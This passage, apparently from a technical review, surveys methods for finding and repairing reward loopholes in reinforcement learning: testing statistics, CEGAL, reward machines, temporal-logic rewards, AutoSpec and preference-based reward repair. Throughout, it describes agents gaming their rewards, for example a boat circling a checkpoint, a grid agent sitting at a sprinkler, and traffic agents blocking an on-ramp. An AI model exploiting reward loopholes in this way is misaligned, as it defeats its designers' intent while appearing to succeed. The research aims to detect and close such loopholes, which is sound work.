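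Both results can be right, because the stress-testing agent does not draw its noise at random. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous of its own samples. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but its noise sequences were far more probable than the agent's, and its collisions were more varied. The agent tended to repeat one pattern, so a high number of failures does not necessarily mean many different ones. Four of the nine collisions from the diffusion method were physically unavoidable by the time the truck needed to brake, so they are weak evidence against the planner.

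Importance sampling can estimate the probability of failure from a biased search. The tester draws configurations from a distribution $q$ that favours failures, and weights each failure by $p/q$, the ratio of its true probability to its probability under $q$. Suppose that one configuration in 10,000 fails, and that $q$ raises this to one in two without changing the relative odds among the failures. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002. If 50 of 100 runs fail, the estimate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001$, which matches the true failure rate. With 100 runs drawn from $p$, the tester would most likely have found no failures.

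The method needs a trustworthy $p$, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that testers of autonomous systems rarely have one. It also goes wrong if $q$ neglects some of the failures. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the cross-entropy method noticeably undersampled two groups of failures and oversampled a rarer one. If the biased search finds no failures, the estimate is zero, which is not a useful upper bound.

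### What retraining does to the evidence

All of this evidence applies to a fixed system, but reward repair keeps changing the system. Once a designer edits the reward and retrains, 300 clean runs of the old policy no longer count as a random test of the new one. However, if the policy is deterministic and the simulator replays the same random events, an old run remains valid as long as the new policy would choose the same action at every recorded step. The tester can check this without simulation and rerun only the configurations where the policies differ, though after training from scratch that will probably be most of them.

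In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use test evidence to improve a policy. They compute a strict and a lenient estimate of the region where a trained policy is safe, generate states that lie between the two, and train the agent further from those states. The guarantee applies only to the policy for which it was calculated, so it must be recalculated after the further training. They also assume that trajectories sampled in training are representative of deployment.

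A claim about the reward needs even more evidence, because two training runs on the same reward can produce different policies, so each sample has to be a whole training run. If 20 independent runs all produce acceptable policies, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such runs produce unacceptable ones. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 runs, all with acceptable policies, or 75 days if each run takes six hours and they run one after another. The result would still apply only to the network size and algorithm used in those runs.

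Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A reward whose policy fails in 1% of configurations has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-run test. If a designer tries up to 20 such rewards, with independent test results, and keeps the first that passes, the chance of accepting one is 63%. The designer can correct for this by allowing each attempt a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after $N$ runs without a failure from $3/N$ to about $6/N$.

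Such corrections don't help if the designer sees which configurations failed and repairs the reward for those. Suppose 3% of all configurations have the loophole, and nine of the 300 test configurations reveal it. A repair that works only for those nine will pass the same test with no failures, while the failure rate on new configurations stays at almost 3%. The 0.3 penalty in the boat race was a repair of this kind.

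The most serious problem is that a learning agent soon stops sampling behaviour at random. If one random action sequence in 10,000 reaches a loophole, a test of 300 random sequences will miss it 97% of the time. Over a million training episodes, an agent still exploring at random would reach it about 100 times, and because the loophole yields a high reward, the agent will learn to go there in every episode. The failure rate then rises from 0.01% to nearly 100%. Warner and colleagues' agent, an optimiser rewarded for collisions, shows how large the gap between random and learned behaviour can be. An attacker who can read a grader's code may find a loophole without exploring.

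### Held-out configurations

The standard remedy is to set aside some configurations for a final test. The loop searches for counterexamples and repairs the reward on one set, and the designer runs the finished policy on another that was not used to choose the reward. If the policy passes, the $3/N$ rule applies.

If the policy fails, the designer will want to see why, but a configuration that someone has studied can no longer serve as a held-out test. One option is to return only a pass or fail result to the loop. A single set of 600 configurations can then be used for up to 20 attempts and still support a 1% bound on the failure rate, because a policy that fails at least 1% of the time has at most a 0.24% chance of passing each attempt. The alternative is to examine the failures, add them to the list of counterexamples and draw 600 new configurations for every attempt. Twenty attempts would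 then require 12,000 runs, which take 33 hours at ten seconds each, compared with 120 hours for the 20 training runs. That extra time is acceptable in a simulator with an automatic judge, but a person who spent a minute on each run would need 200 hours.

Holding out environments for testing is much harder when people build each one by hand. A team with 100 coding environments that sets 20 aside gives up a fifth of its material, and even a perfect result on those 20 only shows a failure rate below 14%. Held-out configurations from the same sampler also miss the cases that the sampler can't produce, so the designer should add some from outside its range, such as longer courses or a new map, although results on these can't be used to estimate a failure probability. An agent may also learn to seek out the loophole, so the designer has to retrain from scratch on the repaired reward, preferably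 with a larger network, before running the held-out test.

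## Repairing rewards built from weights, automata and logical formulas

Once a search has found a counterexample, the reward has to change so that it no longer encourages the bad behaviour. A designer can make the change by hand, or a solver can make it if the reward has an explicit structure, such as a list of weights, a small automaton or a logical formula. The structure limits which repairs are possible. In the boat race, for example, no penalty per step could have the same effect as a rule that rewarded each checkpoint only once.

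### Weights and counterexample paths

In a paper that first appeared in 2017, Zhou and Li made an early and direct use of CEGIS on a reward. Their algorithm, counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL), learns from an expert's demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of state features, $R(s) = \omega \cdot f(s)$, where the weight vector $\omega$ has length at most 1. The features might be closeness to a goal and to a pit.

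For a policy $\pi$, let $\mu_\pi$ be the vector of expected discounted feature totals. The policy's expected return is $\omega \cdot \mu_\pi$, so each policy is a point in feature space and each reward is a direction. Ordinary apprenticeship learning looks for the direction in which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It trains a new policy on that reward, adds it to the set, and repeats until a policy's feature totals are close to the expert's.

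Expert demonstrations mostly show how to succeed and rarely show what to avoid. Zhou and Li's first test was an 8 × 8 grid world in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one and moves at random 20% of the time. None of the 10,000 demonstrations entered an unsafe cell. The learned reward therefore treated unsafe cells much like their neighbours, and the resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's policy.

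CEGAL adds a requirement such as "the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most $p^*$", written in probabilistic computation tree logic. After each round of training, a model checker called PRISM calculates this probability for the new policy. One path cannot break a limit on probability, so a counterexample here is a set of paths into unsafe cells whose probabilities add up to more than $p^*$. With a limit of 20%, three paths with probabilities of 9%, 7% and 5% would be enough. The algorithm computes the expected features of these paths, $\mu_{cex}$, and chooses the next weights by solving

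$$\max_{\|\omega\| \le 1} \; \min_{\pi, \tilde\pi \in \Pi_S,\; cex \in CEX} \; \omega \cdot \big( k(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)(\mu_{\tilde\pi} - \mu_{cex}) \big).$$

$\Pi_S$ is the set of policies that have passed the check, $CEX$ is the set of counterexamples found so far, and $\mu_E$ is the vector of the expert's features. The term multiplied by $k$ favours rewards under which the expert scores higher than the other policies, and the term multiplied by $1-k$ favours rewards under which safe policies score higher than the counterexample paths.

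A made-up example with two features shows the effect of $k$. Suppose the expert's totals are 8 for closeness to the goal and 2 for closeness to the pit, because the demonstrated route passes the pit. The only safe policy found so far stays at the start and scores 0 on both features. The counterexample paths score 4 for the goal and 6 for the pit.

| $k$ | Weight on closeness to goal | Weight on closeness to pit |
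|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.97 |

At $k = 1$ the counterexamples have no influence, and the reward slightly favours being near the pit. At $k = 0.5$ the reward is sensible. At $k = 0.25$ it penalises approaching the goal, because the paths into the pit also made some progress towards the goal.

CEGAL therefore looks for a large $k$ that still gives a safe policy. It starts with $k = 1$ and a lower bound of 0. If the resulting policy is unsafe, it moves $k$ part of the way towards the lower bound (halfway, in the experiments). If the policy is safe, it raises the lower bound to the current $k$ and resets $k$ to 1. It always stops eventually, either because a safe policy matches the expert closely enough or because $k$ has almost reached the lower bound. In the second case, it returns the safe policy closest to the expert. The method needs an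 initial safe policy, such as staying in the first cell, and returns that policy in the worst case.

This is looser than the loop in SKETCH, where every new candidate has to fit the whole list of counterexamples. In CEGAL, counterexamples only influence the weights, and they lose that influence each time $k$ returns to 1, so the algorithm can propose a policy that repeats an old failure. The result is safe because CEGAL only returns a policy that has passed the model checker.

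In the grid world, CEGAL reduced the chance of entering an unsafe cell from 82.6% to 19.0% under a 20% limit, and to 4.2% under a 5% limit. Zhou and Li also tested it on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the pole must not lean more than 20 degrees while the cart is more than 0.3 from the centre on the same side. In mountain-car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with speed limits near both hilltops.

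| Task | Limit on violations | Probability of violation | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (more steps are better) | None | 49.1% | 165 |
| | 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| | 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| | 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Mountain-car (fewer steps are better) | None | 69.2% | 54 |
| | 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| | 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| | 20% | 4.9% | Never reached the top |

Safer policies usually performed worse, and in mountain-car, the car could not do its task within the 66 steps allowed under a 20% limit. In cart-pole, however, the policy found under the 10% limit was safer and performed better than the one found under the 30% limit, so the search over $k$ evidently doesn't find the best policy that a limit allows.

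The violation figures for cart-pole and mountain-car also need care. Zhou and Li treated the dynamics of both tasks as unknown, built a model of each from sampled data, and ran the model checker on these models, so the 7.2% is the violation rate in a model, not necessarily in the real simulator. The step counts come from 5,000 runs in the real simulator. Counting violations in those runs would have given the actual rate to within a point or two, but the paper doesn't report this count.

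CEGAL is designed to produce a safe policy, but the weights behind that policy also define a repaired reward that others could use for training. The safety guarantee doesn't extend to this reward, because the model checker examines only one optimal policy for each set of weights. The repair also depends on the features. In the grid world, the four features measured distance to the cells with the highest and lowest true reward, so the solver could mark dangerous areas. It could not have done so if the features had measured only distance to the goal.

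In *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, Ghosh, Jha and colleagues correct the reward in one step rather than iteratively. They assume that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, multiply the probability of every rule-breaking trajectory by $e^{-\lambda}$, and then fit new weights to the corrected probabilities. Suppose three trajectories have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first breaks a rule. With $\lambda = 5$, the probabilities after renormalizing are 0.7%, 59.6% and 39.7%, so the other two trajectories keep their relative odds. This reweighting changes the original preferences as little as possible. However, the new weights apply to the same features, so if those features can't distinguish rule-breaking trajectories from the rest, the fitted reward will not reproduce the corrected probabilities.

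### Reward machines

A reward machine can reward a checkpoint only the first time the agent reaches it, which a weighted sum of state features can't do. At each step, the latest events and the machine's current state determine the reward and the machine's next state. The agent observes the machine's state along with the environment's, so ordinary learning algorithms still work.

In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) let an agent learn the reward machine while it trains, starting from a guess. When the rewards in an episode differ from the machine's predictions, the algorithm stores the episode's events and rewards as a counterexample. It then infers the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored counterexample. A SAT solver can do this by looking for a machine with one state, then two, and so on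 until one fits.

In this setting, the environment's reward is correct by definition, and the machine is the agent's model of it. If that reward has a loophole, a perfectly inferred machine will have it too. To repair the reward itself, a judge would have to specify what reward each event in the trace should have received, but the inference step could stay the same.

The reappearing checkpoint from the boat race is a small example. Suppose the machine's state can change only on a hit, and the original machine has a single state, A, in which every hit earns 1 point. The direct route earns 15 points.

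| Round | Trace the judge adds | Smallest machine found | Circling earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | A: a hit pays 1, stay in A | 30 |
| 1 | Two hits, which should pay 1, 0 | A: a hit pays 1, go to B. B: a hit pays 0, go to A | 22 |
| 2 | Sixteen hits, which should pay 1, then 0 each time | A: a hit pays 1, go to B. B: a hit pays 0, stay in B | 15 |

The trace in round 1 comes from an early run in which the boat hit the checkpoint twice before heading for the finish. A one-state machine cannot fit it, because the same event in the same state would have to give a reward of both 1 and 0. Two states are enough, but the trace ends at the second hit and so doesn't determine which state the machine should enter next. The solver happened to send it back to A. The machine then rewards every other hit, so circling still earns more than the direct route, and the next training run learns to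 circle. The sixteen-hit trace rules that machine out. Under the final machine, circling earns only as much as the direct route, and a small step penalty makes the direct route better.

The judge saw only two traces, but the final machine is right for every checkpoint interval and any number of laps because the solver favors small machines. A machine that started giving reward again at the seventeenth hit would also fit the list, but it would need enough states to count that far. The same preference didn't prevent the mistake in round 1, so it helps but doesn't guarantee that the machine matches the judge's intent.

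Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that merges states as long as the result still fits the traces. The proof of convergence doesn't cover this method, but it worked well. In one task, a car had to stop for exactly one step at intersections on ordinary roads and never stop on priority roads. The agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two methods without a reward machine still earned almost no reward after two million.

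In one typical run of that task, the inferred machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on every sequence of events that could occur on the map. That is enough for that map, but other sequences may become possible on a new one, and the inferred machine could give the wrong rewards for them. A repaired machine has the same weakness if its counterexamples all come from a narrow set of configurations.

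Waiting for an informative trace to turn up by chance can be slow. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) have the agent search for one. Their method is based on L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query is used to check whether a particular sequence of events and rewards is genuine. To answer it, the agent receives an artificial reward for each event it produces in the right order. If it hasn't completed the sequence after 500 episodes, the algorithm provisionally answers "no". An equivalence query is used to check whether the current machine is correct. The agent trains with that machine until the environment gives a reward the machine did not predict, which is a counterexample.

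In an office grid world with a task of four visits in a fixed order, this method reached an optimal policy after about 200,000 steps, while the earlier passive method had not reached one after a million. The gap was much smaller on a longer task, where this method took 4.0 million steps and the passive method took 4.5 million. An agent that answers equivalence queries by training can find counterexamples to a hypothesis but cannot prove it correct.

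Active queries are attractive for reward repair because they identify the trace that would be most useful for the judge to label. After round 1 of the boat example, asking the judge about a third hit would have settled the matter without another full training run.

All of this assumes clean data, but a judge makes mistakes. If the second hit earns a reward of 0 in one trace and 1 in another, no machine fits both. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes this problem for noisy rewards and gives a baseline remedy of replaying the counterexample many times and averaging the rewards before inferring a machine. Averaging would not correct a judge's systematic errors. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) shows that there may also be no machine that matches the observed rewards if the agent has wrong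 beliefs about where events occur.

A less strict approach lets the solver leave some traces unexplained, with a penalty for each. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) set each trace's penalty according to how certain its event detections are. Their solver minimises the length of the machine's description plus the penalties of the traces it fails to explain. If a doubtful trace has a penalty of 5 and explaining it would add 12 to the description, the solver leaves it unexplained. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents given a handcrafted machine. The noise in these experiments was in the event detectors, but the same scoring could probably keep a judge's single false alarm from distorting every later repair. The solver may also ignore a genuine counterexample, so a designer should look at the traces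 it leaves out.

Someone still has to decide which events the reward machine can read. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) relaxes this requirement by having a SAT solver infer the event labels together with the machine's transitions. The solver works from pairs of trajectories that must lead to different machine states. Inferring the labels as well gives the solver more freedom, and presumably more ways to fit a short list of counterexamples wrongly.

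### Robustness as a reward

If the designer can write the task as a temporal-logic formula, its robustness, the margin that falsifiers minimise, can serve as the reward to maximise. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, propose this as an answer to reward hacking. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm must reach a goal and stay within 0.2 of it while keeping clear of two round obstacles. With $d_g$ for the distance to the goal, and $d_i$ and $r_i$ for the distance to obstacle $i$ and its radius, the reward for a whole run is

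$$\min\Big( \max_t \min_{t' \ge t} \big(0.2 - d_g(t')\big),\;\; \min_t \big(d_1(t) - r_1\big),\;\; \min_t \big(d_2(t) - r_2\big) \Big).$$

One of the handwritten rewards used as a baseline gives 5 points at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. If these points add up over the run, an arm that reaches the goal one step sooner by spending one step inside an obstacle gains a net 3 points. The robustness reward doesn't have this loophole, because any run that enters an obstacle scores below zero and any run that does the task properly scores above zero. Unlike in a weighted sum, success on one part of the formula can't offset failure on another.

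After a counterexample, the designer can sometimes repair the reward simply by joining a new clause to the formula with "and". The reward then becomes the smaller of the old formula's robustness and the new clause's. In a deterministic environment, if some run satisfies the whole formula, every optimal run satisfies the new clause and all the earlier ones.

Li and colleagues found that agents trained on robustness learned faster and ended with higher robustness than agents trained on handwritten rewards. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since only its agents directly optimised the quantity measured.

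The argument is weaker when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula in every run with a robustness of 1, while another reaches 10 in 30% of runs and −1 in the rest. The averages are 1 and 2.3, so an agent that maximises expected robustness prefers the policy that violates the formula 70% of the time. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore reject expected robustness as an objective. They translate the formula into a kind of reward machine with clocks, built so that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Robustness depends on the whole history of a run, but the machine stores only what is needed to judge the formula. In their experiments, agents trained with these machines satisfied long-horizon formulas more often than agents trained on robustness.

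Robustness also works poorly as a training reward, because an agent gets no credit for improving on any clause but the worst. Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, call this the shadowing problem and propose a smoother formula in which every clause contributes. Their controllers outperformed those trained with other versions of robustness. But their formula is not sound, so a positive value no longer implies that the run satisfies the requirement. None of the five versions they compare is both sound and smooth. They argue that a training reward doesn't need soundness, which seems reasonable if the aim is faster learning and someone checks the result against the original definition. But soundness is the most valuable property for closing loopholes, and without it an agent may again be able to offset a violation with a large margin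 elsewhere.

Any requirement missing from the formula is also missing from the reward. Li and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that makes a mess to earn points for clearing it up. A formula that requires only "eventually the floor is clean" permits the same behaviour, so the designer needs to add "never put dirt on the floor".

### Refining the formula automatically

A program can also rewrite the formula. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which works on tasks made up of steps such as "reach this region while staying in that one". It draws the task as a graph whose edges are the individual steps and trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples its runs and tries four changes in order:

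1. Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and remove places where runs failed from the safe region.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along the successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to states from which runs tend to succeed.
4. Add a detour through another region already in the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original one. In a nine-room grid, for example, the goal region included a blocked room where agents got stuck. AutoSpec removed that room from the goal, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%. On randomly generated 100-room grids, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, and the average running time increased from 240 to 390 seconds.

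AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with an algorithm that divided training across all the edges at once, several edges had no successful runs, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

AutoSpec repairs formulas that are correct but hard to learn from, rather than formulas with loopholes. It changes a formula only when agents fail to satisfy it, and an agent that exploits a loophole does satisfy it, so the loophole triggers no repair. AutoSpec could even make the problem worse. If some runs on an edge fail and all the successful ones exploit the same loophole, shrinking the target to the places the successful runs reached may exclude the intended solution and keep the loophole. The proof would still hold, because it compares the new formula only with the old one, not with what the designer wanted.

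The same four changes might help with loopholes if a judge decided which runs count as successes. Removing the regions where rejected runs went wrong would then tighten the formula against the exploit, and the proof would ensure that the change did not allow any behaviour the old formula had ruled out. But there would still have to be a region to remove. A boat circling a checkpoint uses the same water as one racing past it, so a repair that only redraws regions could not rule out the circling and still allow the racing.

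## Repairing a reward with a correction learned from preferences

Weights, automata and formulas give a solver parts to change. When a reward has no such parts, or nobody can say which feature is missing, a designer can leave it as it is and train a neural network to correct its output. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). The repaired reward in round $t$ is

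$$\hat r_t(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s'),$$

where the network $g_t$ learns from judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The method relies on the idea that a proxy with a terrible best policy may be wrong about only a few transitions. Correcting those should take fewer judgements than learning a whole reward from scratch.

### One round of repair

PBRR needs a reference policy, for example one trained to imitate a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

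1. Train a policy on the current reward. In the first round $g$ is zero, so this is the original proxy.
2. Record $k$ trajectories from the trained policy and $k$ from the reference policy.
3. Pair each of the first with each of the second, and ask a judge which trajectory in each of the $k^2$ pairs is better.
4. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds and fit a new $g$, starting from fresh weights, to the whole collection.

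The full algorithm also checks whether some other pair of policies would be more informative to compare. The algorithm's regret bound depends on this check, but the check is intractable for neural-network rewards, so the main experiments omit it.

The correction is computed from one transition at a time, so unless the state records earlier hits, it could only reduce the reward for every checkpoint hit in the boat race.

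### Why the loss prefers to lower rewards

The usual way to fit a reward to preferences is to minimise a cross-entropy loss. With $\tau^+$ for the preferred trajectory in a pair, $\tau^-$ for the other and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(\hat r_t(\tau^+) - \hat r_t(\tau^-)\big).$$

Only the difference between the two returns matters here, so raising the better trajectory works as well as lowering the worse one. PBRR adds two terms to break the tie:

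$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^+ + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^-$$

$\mathcal{L}^+$ applies to pairs that the reward already ranks correctly and discourages any correction to them. $\mathcal{L}^-$ applies to misranked pairs and discourages raising the reward of the preferred trajectory, so the correction can match the preference with less penalty by lowering the reward of the other trajectory. Each term's weight is 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so both terms fade as the repair proceeds.

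An invented example shows why the direction matters. Suppose three possible runs share no transitions. The first exploits a loophole and has a proxy return of 5. The second is the reference run, with a return of 3. The third does the task well and has a return of 4, but nobody has seen it yet. The judge prefers the reference run to the first, but the proxy gives that preference a probability of only $\sigma(3-5) = 12\%$. Reversing the gap from −2 to +2 raises the probability to 88%. Suppose also that 100 correctly ranked pairs are on file, so that $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, and for simplicity let $\mathcal{L}^-$ be the square of the amount added to the preferred run.

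| | Loophole run | Reference run | Unseen good run | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ | $\lambda_2\mathcal{L}^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Correction split evenly | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Loophole run lowered only | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.13 | 0 |

The plain loss is the same for the last two rows, and gradient descent from zero would split the correction evenly. The next policy would then copy the reference run. With the extra term, lowering the loophole run's reward gives a smaller loss, and the next policy follows the good run, which nobody has compared with any other run.

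This works because the proxy already ranked the good run above the reference run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call such a proxy optimistic, meaning that its mistakes consist of giving too much reward to bad behaviour. If the good run had started at 2, lowering the loophole run would have left the reference run ranked first.

### Four environments with known loopholes

The experiments used four reward-hacking environments from Pan and colleagues, including the highway merge. In the grid world, the agent should water nine tomatoes, but a sprinkler cell makes them all look watered.

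| Environment | What the best policy for the proxy does | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid world | Stays at the sprinkler | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic control | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a human-driving model | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
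| Pandemic policy | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real government responses | 6,241 |

The answers for all these pairs came from the simulated Bradley–Terry judge described earlier, not from people.

Two of the rival methods learned a reward from scratch. One asked about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward networks disagreed most, and the other compared the reference policy with a policy kept close to it. Two others learned an additive correction with the plain loss, one with a constraint to stay near the reference policy and one without. A fifth trained on the unrepaired proxy under such a constraint. A policy trained on the true reward provided the best achievable score for comparison.

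After two updates, PBRR had a clearly higher true return than every rival in three of the four environments and matched learning from scratch with the ensemble in the fourth, traffic control. By then it had used 722 preferences each in the grid world and traffic control, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. At the end of the preference budget, it matched or beat every rival in all four environments and had clearly overtaken its reference policy in each. Several rivals reached similar scores at some point but fell back as more preferences came in, and a designer without access to the true return would not know when to stop them.

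These results averaged three random seeds, which is few for methods whose results vary this much. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later ran six more seeds for PBRR and the four baselines that learn from preferences. PBRR was significantly better than all four in at least one round in every environment except traffic control. This is a lenient test, because PBRR had several rounds in which to pass it. Two other results are more persuasive. From the second round on, PBRR's interquartile mean was never below any baseline's in any environment, and no baseline was significantly better than PBRR once preference collection began.

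The researchers chose settings for the reward networks using preferences over trajectories, some of which came from a policy trained on the true reward. A real designer would not have such a policy. The competing methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores may be a little higher than a designer would get in practice.

### Which part of the method does the work

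PBRR with only the plain loss was less stable and scored lower in all four environments. In the grid world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced the failure to the cause the toy example predicts. The reference policy visits three tomatoes, and its trajectories are usually preferred in the early comparisons. The plain loss therefore raises the reward around those three tomatoes, and the next policy goes there and misses the ones on the other side of the grid.

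Even with PBRR's loss, the rival correction methods were less efficient than PBRR except in traffic control, so the comparison with a reference policy matters too. The loss's two extra terms seem partly redundant, since dropping either one did no harm in the grid world or in traffic control. Dropping $\mathcal{L}^+$ did more harm than dropping $\mathcal{L}^-$ in the pandemic environment, while the reverse was true for insulin. Replacing half of the pairs with comparisons between two runs of the trained policy slowed early progress in the grid world and the pandemic environment, but eventually gave better results in the latter.

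### Residual reward models and ITERS

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the rival methods. It also adds a learned correction to a given reward, but it fits the correction with the plain loss and compares the agent's own runs with each other. Cao and colleagues wanted to teach robots faster, and they succeeded. In a simulated button-pressing task where 10% of the preferences were wrong, a robot succeeded 16% of the time when it learned its reward from scratch and 98.8% of the time when it started with a handwritten reward.

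The same design did badly in the tomato grid world. The first policy headed straight for the sprinkler, so the judge only saw runs that did this. It preferred the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward along that path, and the agent never explored the top half of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robots did well because their starting rewards already led them towards the task. This is plausible but incomplete, since Cao and colleagues also reached 100% success in button-pressing with a starting reward whose sign they had flipped. Their network takes the starting reward as an input and learned to invert it. A flipped reward is wrong everywhere in the same way, which may make it easier to correct than one that is wrong only at the sprinkler.

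Residual reward models also rescale the starting reward to a standard deviation of 1 and limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step. If a loophole earns 3 per step on that scale and honest behaviour earns 0, the largest possible correction lowers the loophole to 2 and raises honest behaviour to 1, so the loophole still earns more, however many preferences the judge supplies.

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced ITERS, a method in which users explain their judgements of the agent's behaviour. After each stretch of training, the user sees the ten runs that score highest under the current reward and marks any segment that shows unwanted behaviour. The user also says what was wrong with it by pointing to a state feature, to the actions, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a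 week". The program turns each marked segment into 10,000 similar ones by keeping the part the user named and randomising the rest. A network learns to recognise these segments, and its output becomes a penalty that grows each time the user marks the same behaviour again.

In one test, a grid-world agent lost a point for each step forward but nothing for turning, so it spun on the spot. ITERS needed an average of three marked segments to get the agent to the goal. It needed an average of 4.34 for an inventory task and 123.33 for a highway task, where the car changed lanes too often in many different ways.

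These numbers leave out most of the effort, so they can't be compared directly with PBRR's hundreds or thousands of comparisons. Fifty rounds of ten runs each mean 500 runs to watch. The explanations also supplied much of the answer. In the inventory task, the simulated user's rule was exactly the constraint missing from the reward, so a designer who could state it could have written it into the reward directly. Gajcin and colleagues ran no study with real users, and they chose the strength of the penalty by hand. In the highway task, only the largest of the three values worked.

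One structural advantage of ITERS is that its penalty depends on the last several steps. A five-step window can reveal that a boat is hitting the same checkpoint every four steps, but not every ten.

### Training as the search for counterexamples

In PBRR, a counterexample is a pair of runs in which the current reward gives the trained policy's run a higher return than the reference run, but the judge prefers the reference run. Refitting to all past answers corresponds to keeping a growing list of counterexamples in CEGIS. But the fit is approximate, so a new correction can misrank an old pair, and the algorithm doesn't prevent this.

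The training run itself searches for loopholes, without a separate falsifier, so every loophole it finds is one that an agent actually learns to use. But it finds only the loophole that the agent currently exploits. Suppose three unrelated loopholes earn 10, 9 and 8 points and the intended behaviour earns 6. The first round exposes the first loophole, and the second stays hidden until the correction lowers the first below 9 points. Closing all three takes at least three training runs and three batches of preferences, unless the correction for one generalises to another. If the budget runs out after two rounds, the third loophole remains open and undiscovered.

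The counterexamples found also depend on the policy's initial weights. In three of the environments, each new policy started from the reference policy's weights. In the grid world it started from random weights, because with the reference weights the agent did not hack even the original proxy, which had an obvious loophole. A designer who had used the reference weights there would have found no counterexample. The loop also has no step that searches for unusual configurations. It uses only those the simulator happens to produce, so a falsifier like those used for gearboxes could help by supplying more.

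The search can also end too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example in which the repaired policy beats the reference policy but is not the best available. The reward now matches the judge's preference in every comparison, so the loss discourages further changes and the algorithm never finds the best action. Their theorem for this version of the algorithm therefore guarantees only that, under strong assumptions, the resulting policy is no worse than the reference.

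### How good the reference policy has to be

The most surprising result is that replacing the reference policy with an untrained network with random weights worked about as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy's usefulness depends on how well it covers states and actions that the trained policy neglects, and that a random policy is good enough for many tasks.

That conclusion probably depends on how bad the loopholes are, because a milder loophole takes a better reference policy to expose. In these environments, the hacking agent does so badly that even a random policy can look better. But a judge would surely prefer the boat that circles for 60 steps and then finishes to a boat drifting at random. The proxy would rank them the same way, so the loss would preserve the reward for circling. Only a reference boat that goes straight to the finish exposes the problem.

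PBRR's performance also depends on the starting reward. In the grid world, PBRR still came close to the best score when the proxy penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, which breaks the assumption of optimism, but it needed more preferences. It took a single round to repair a traffic reward that lacked the term for speed. When the proxy was a randomly initialised network, PBRR did not come near the best score, and learning a reward from scratch would probably be better.

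### Simulated judges

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how much noise PBRR tolerates in the grid world. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but performance fell when the noise lowered the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 75%.

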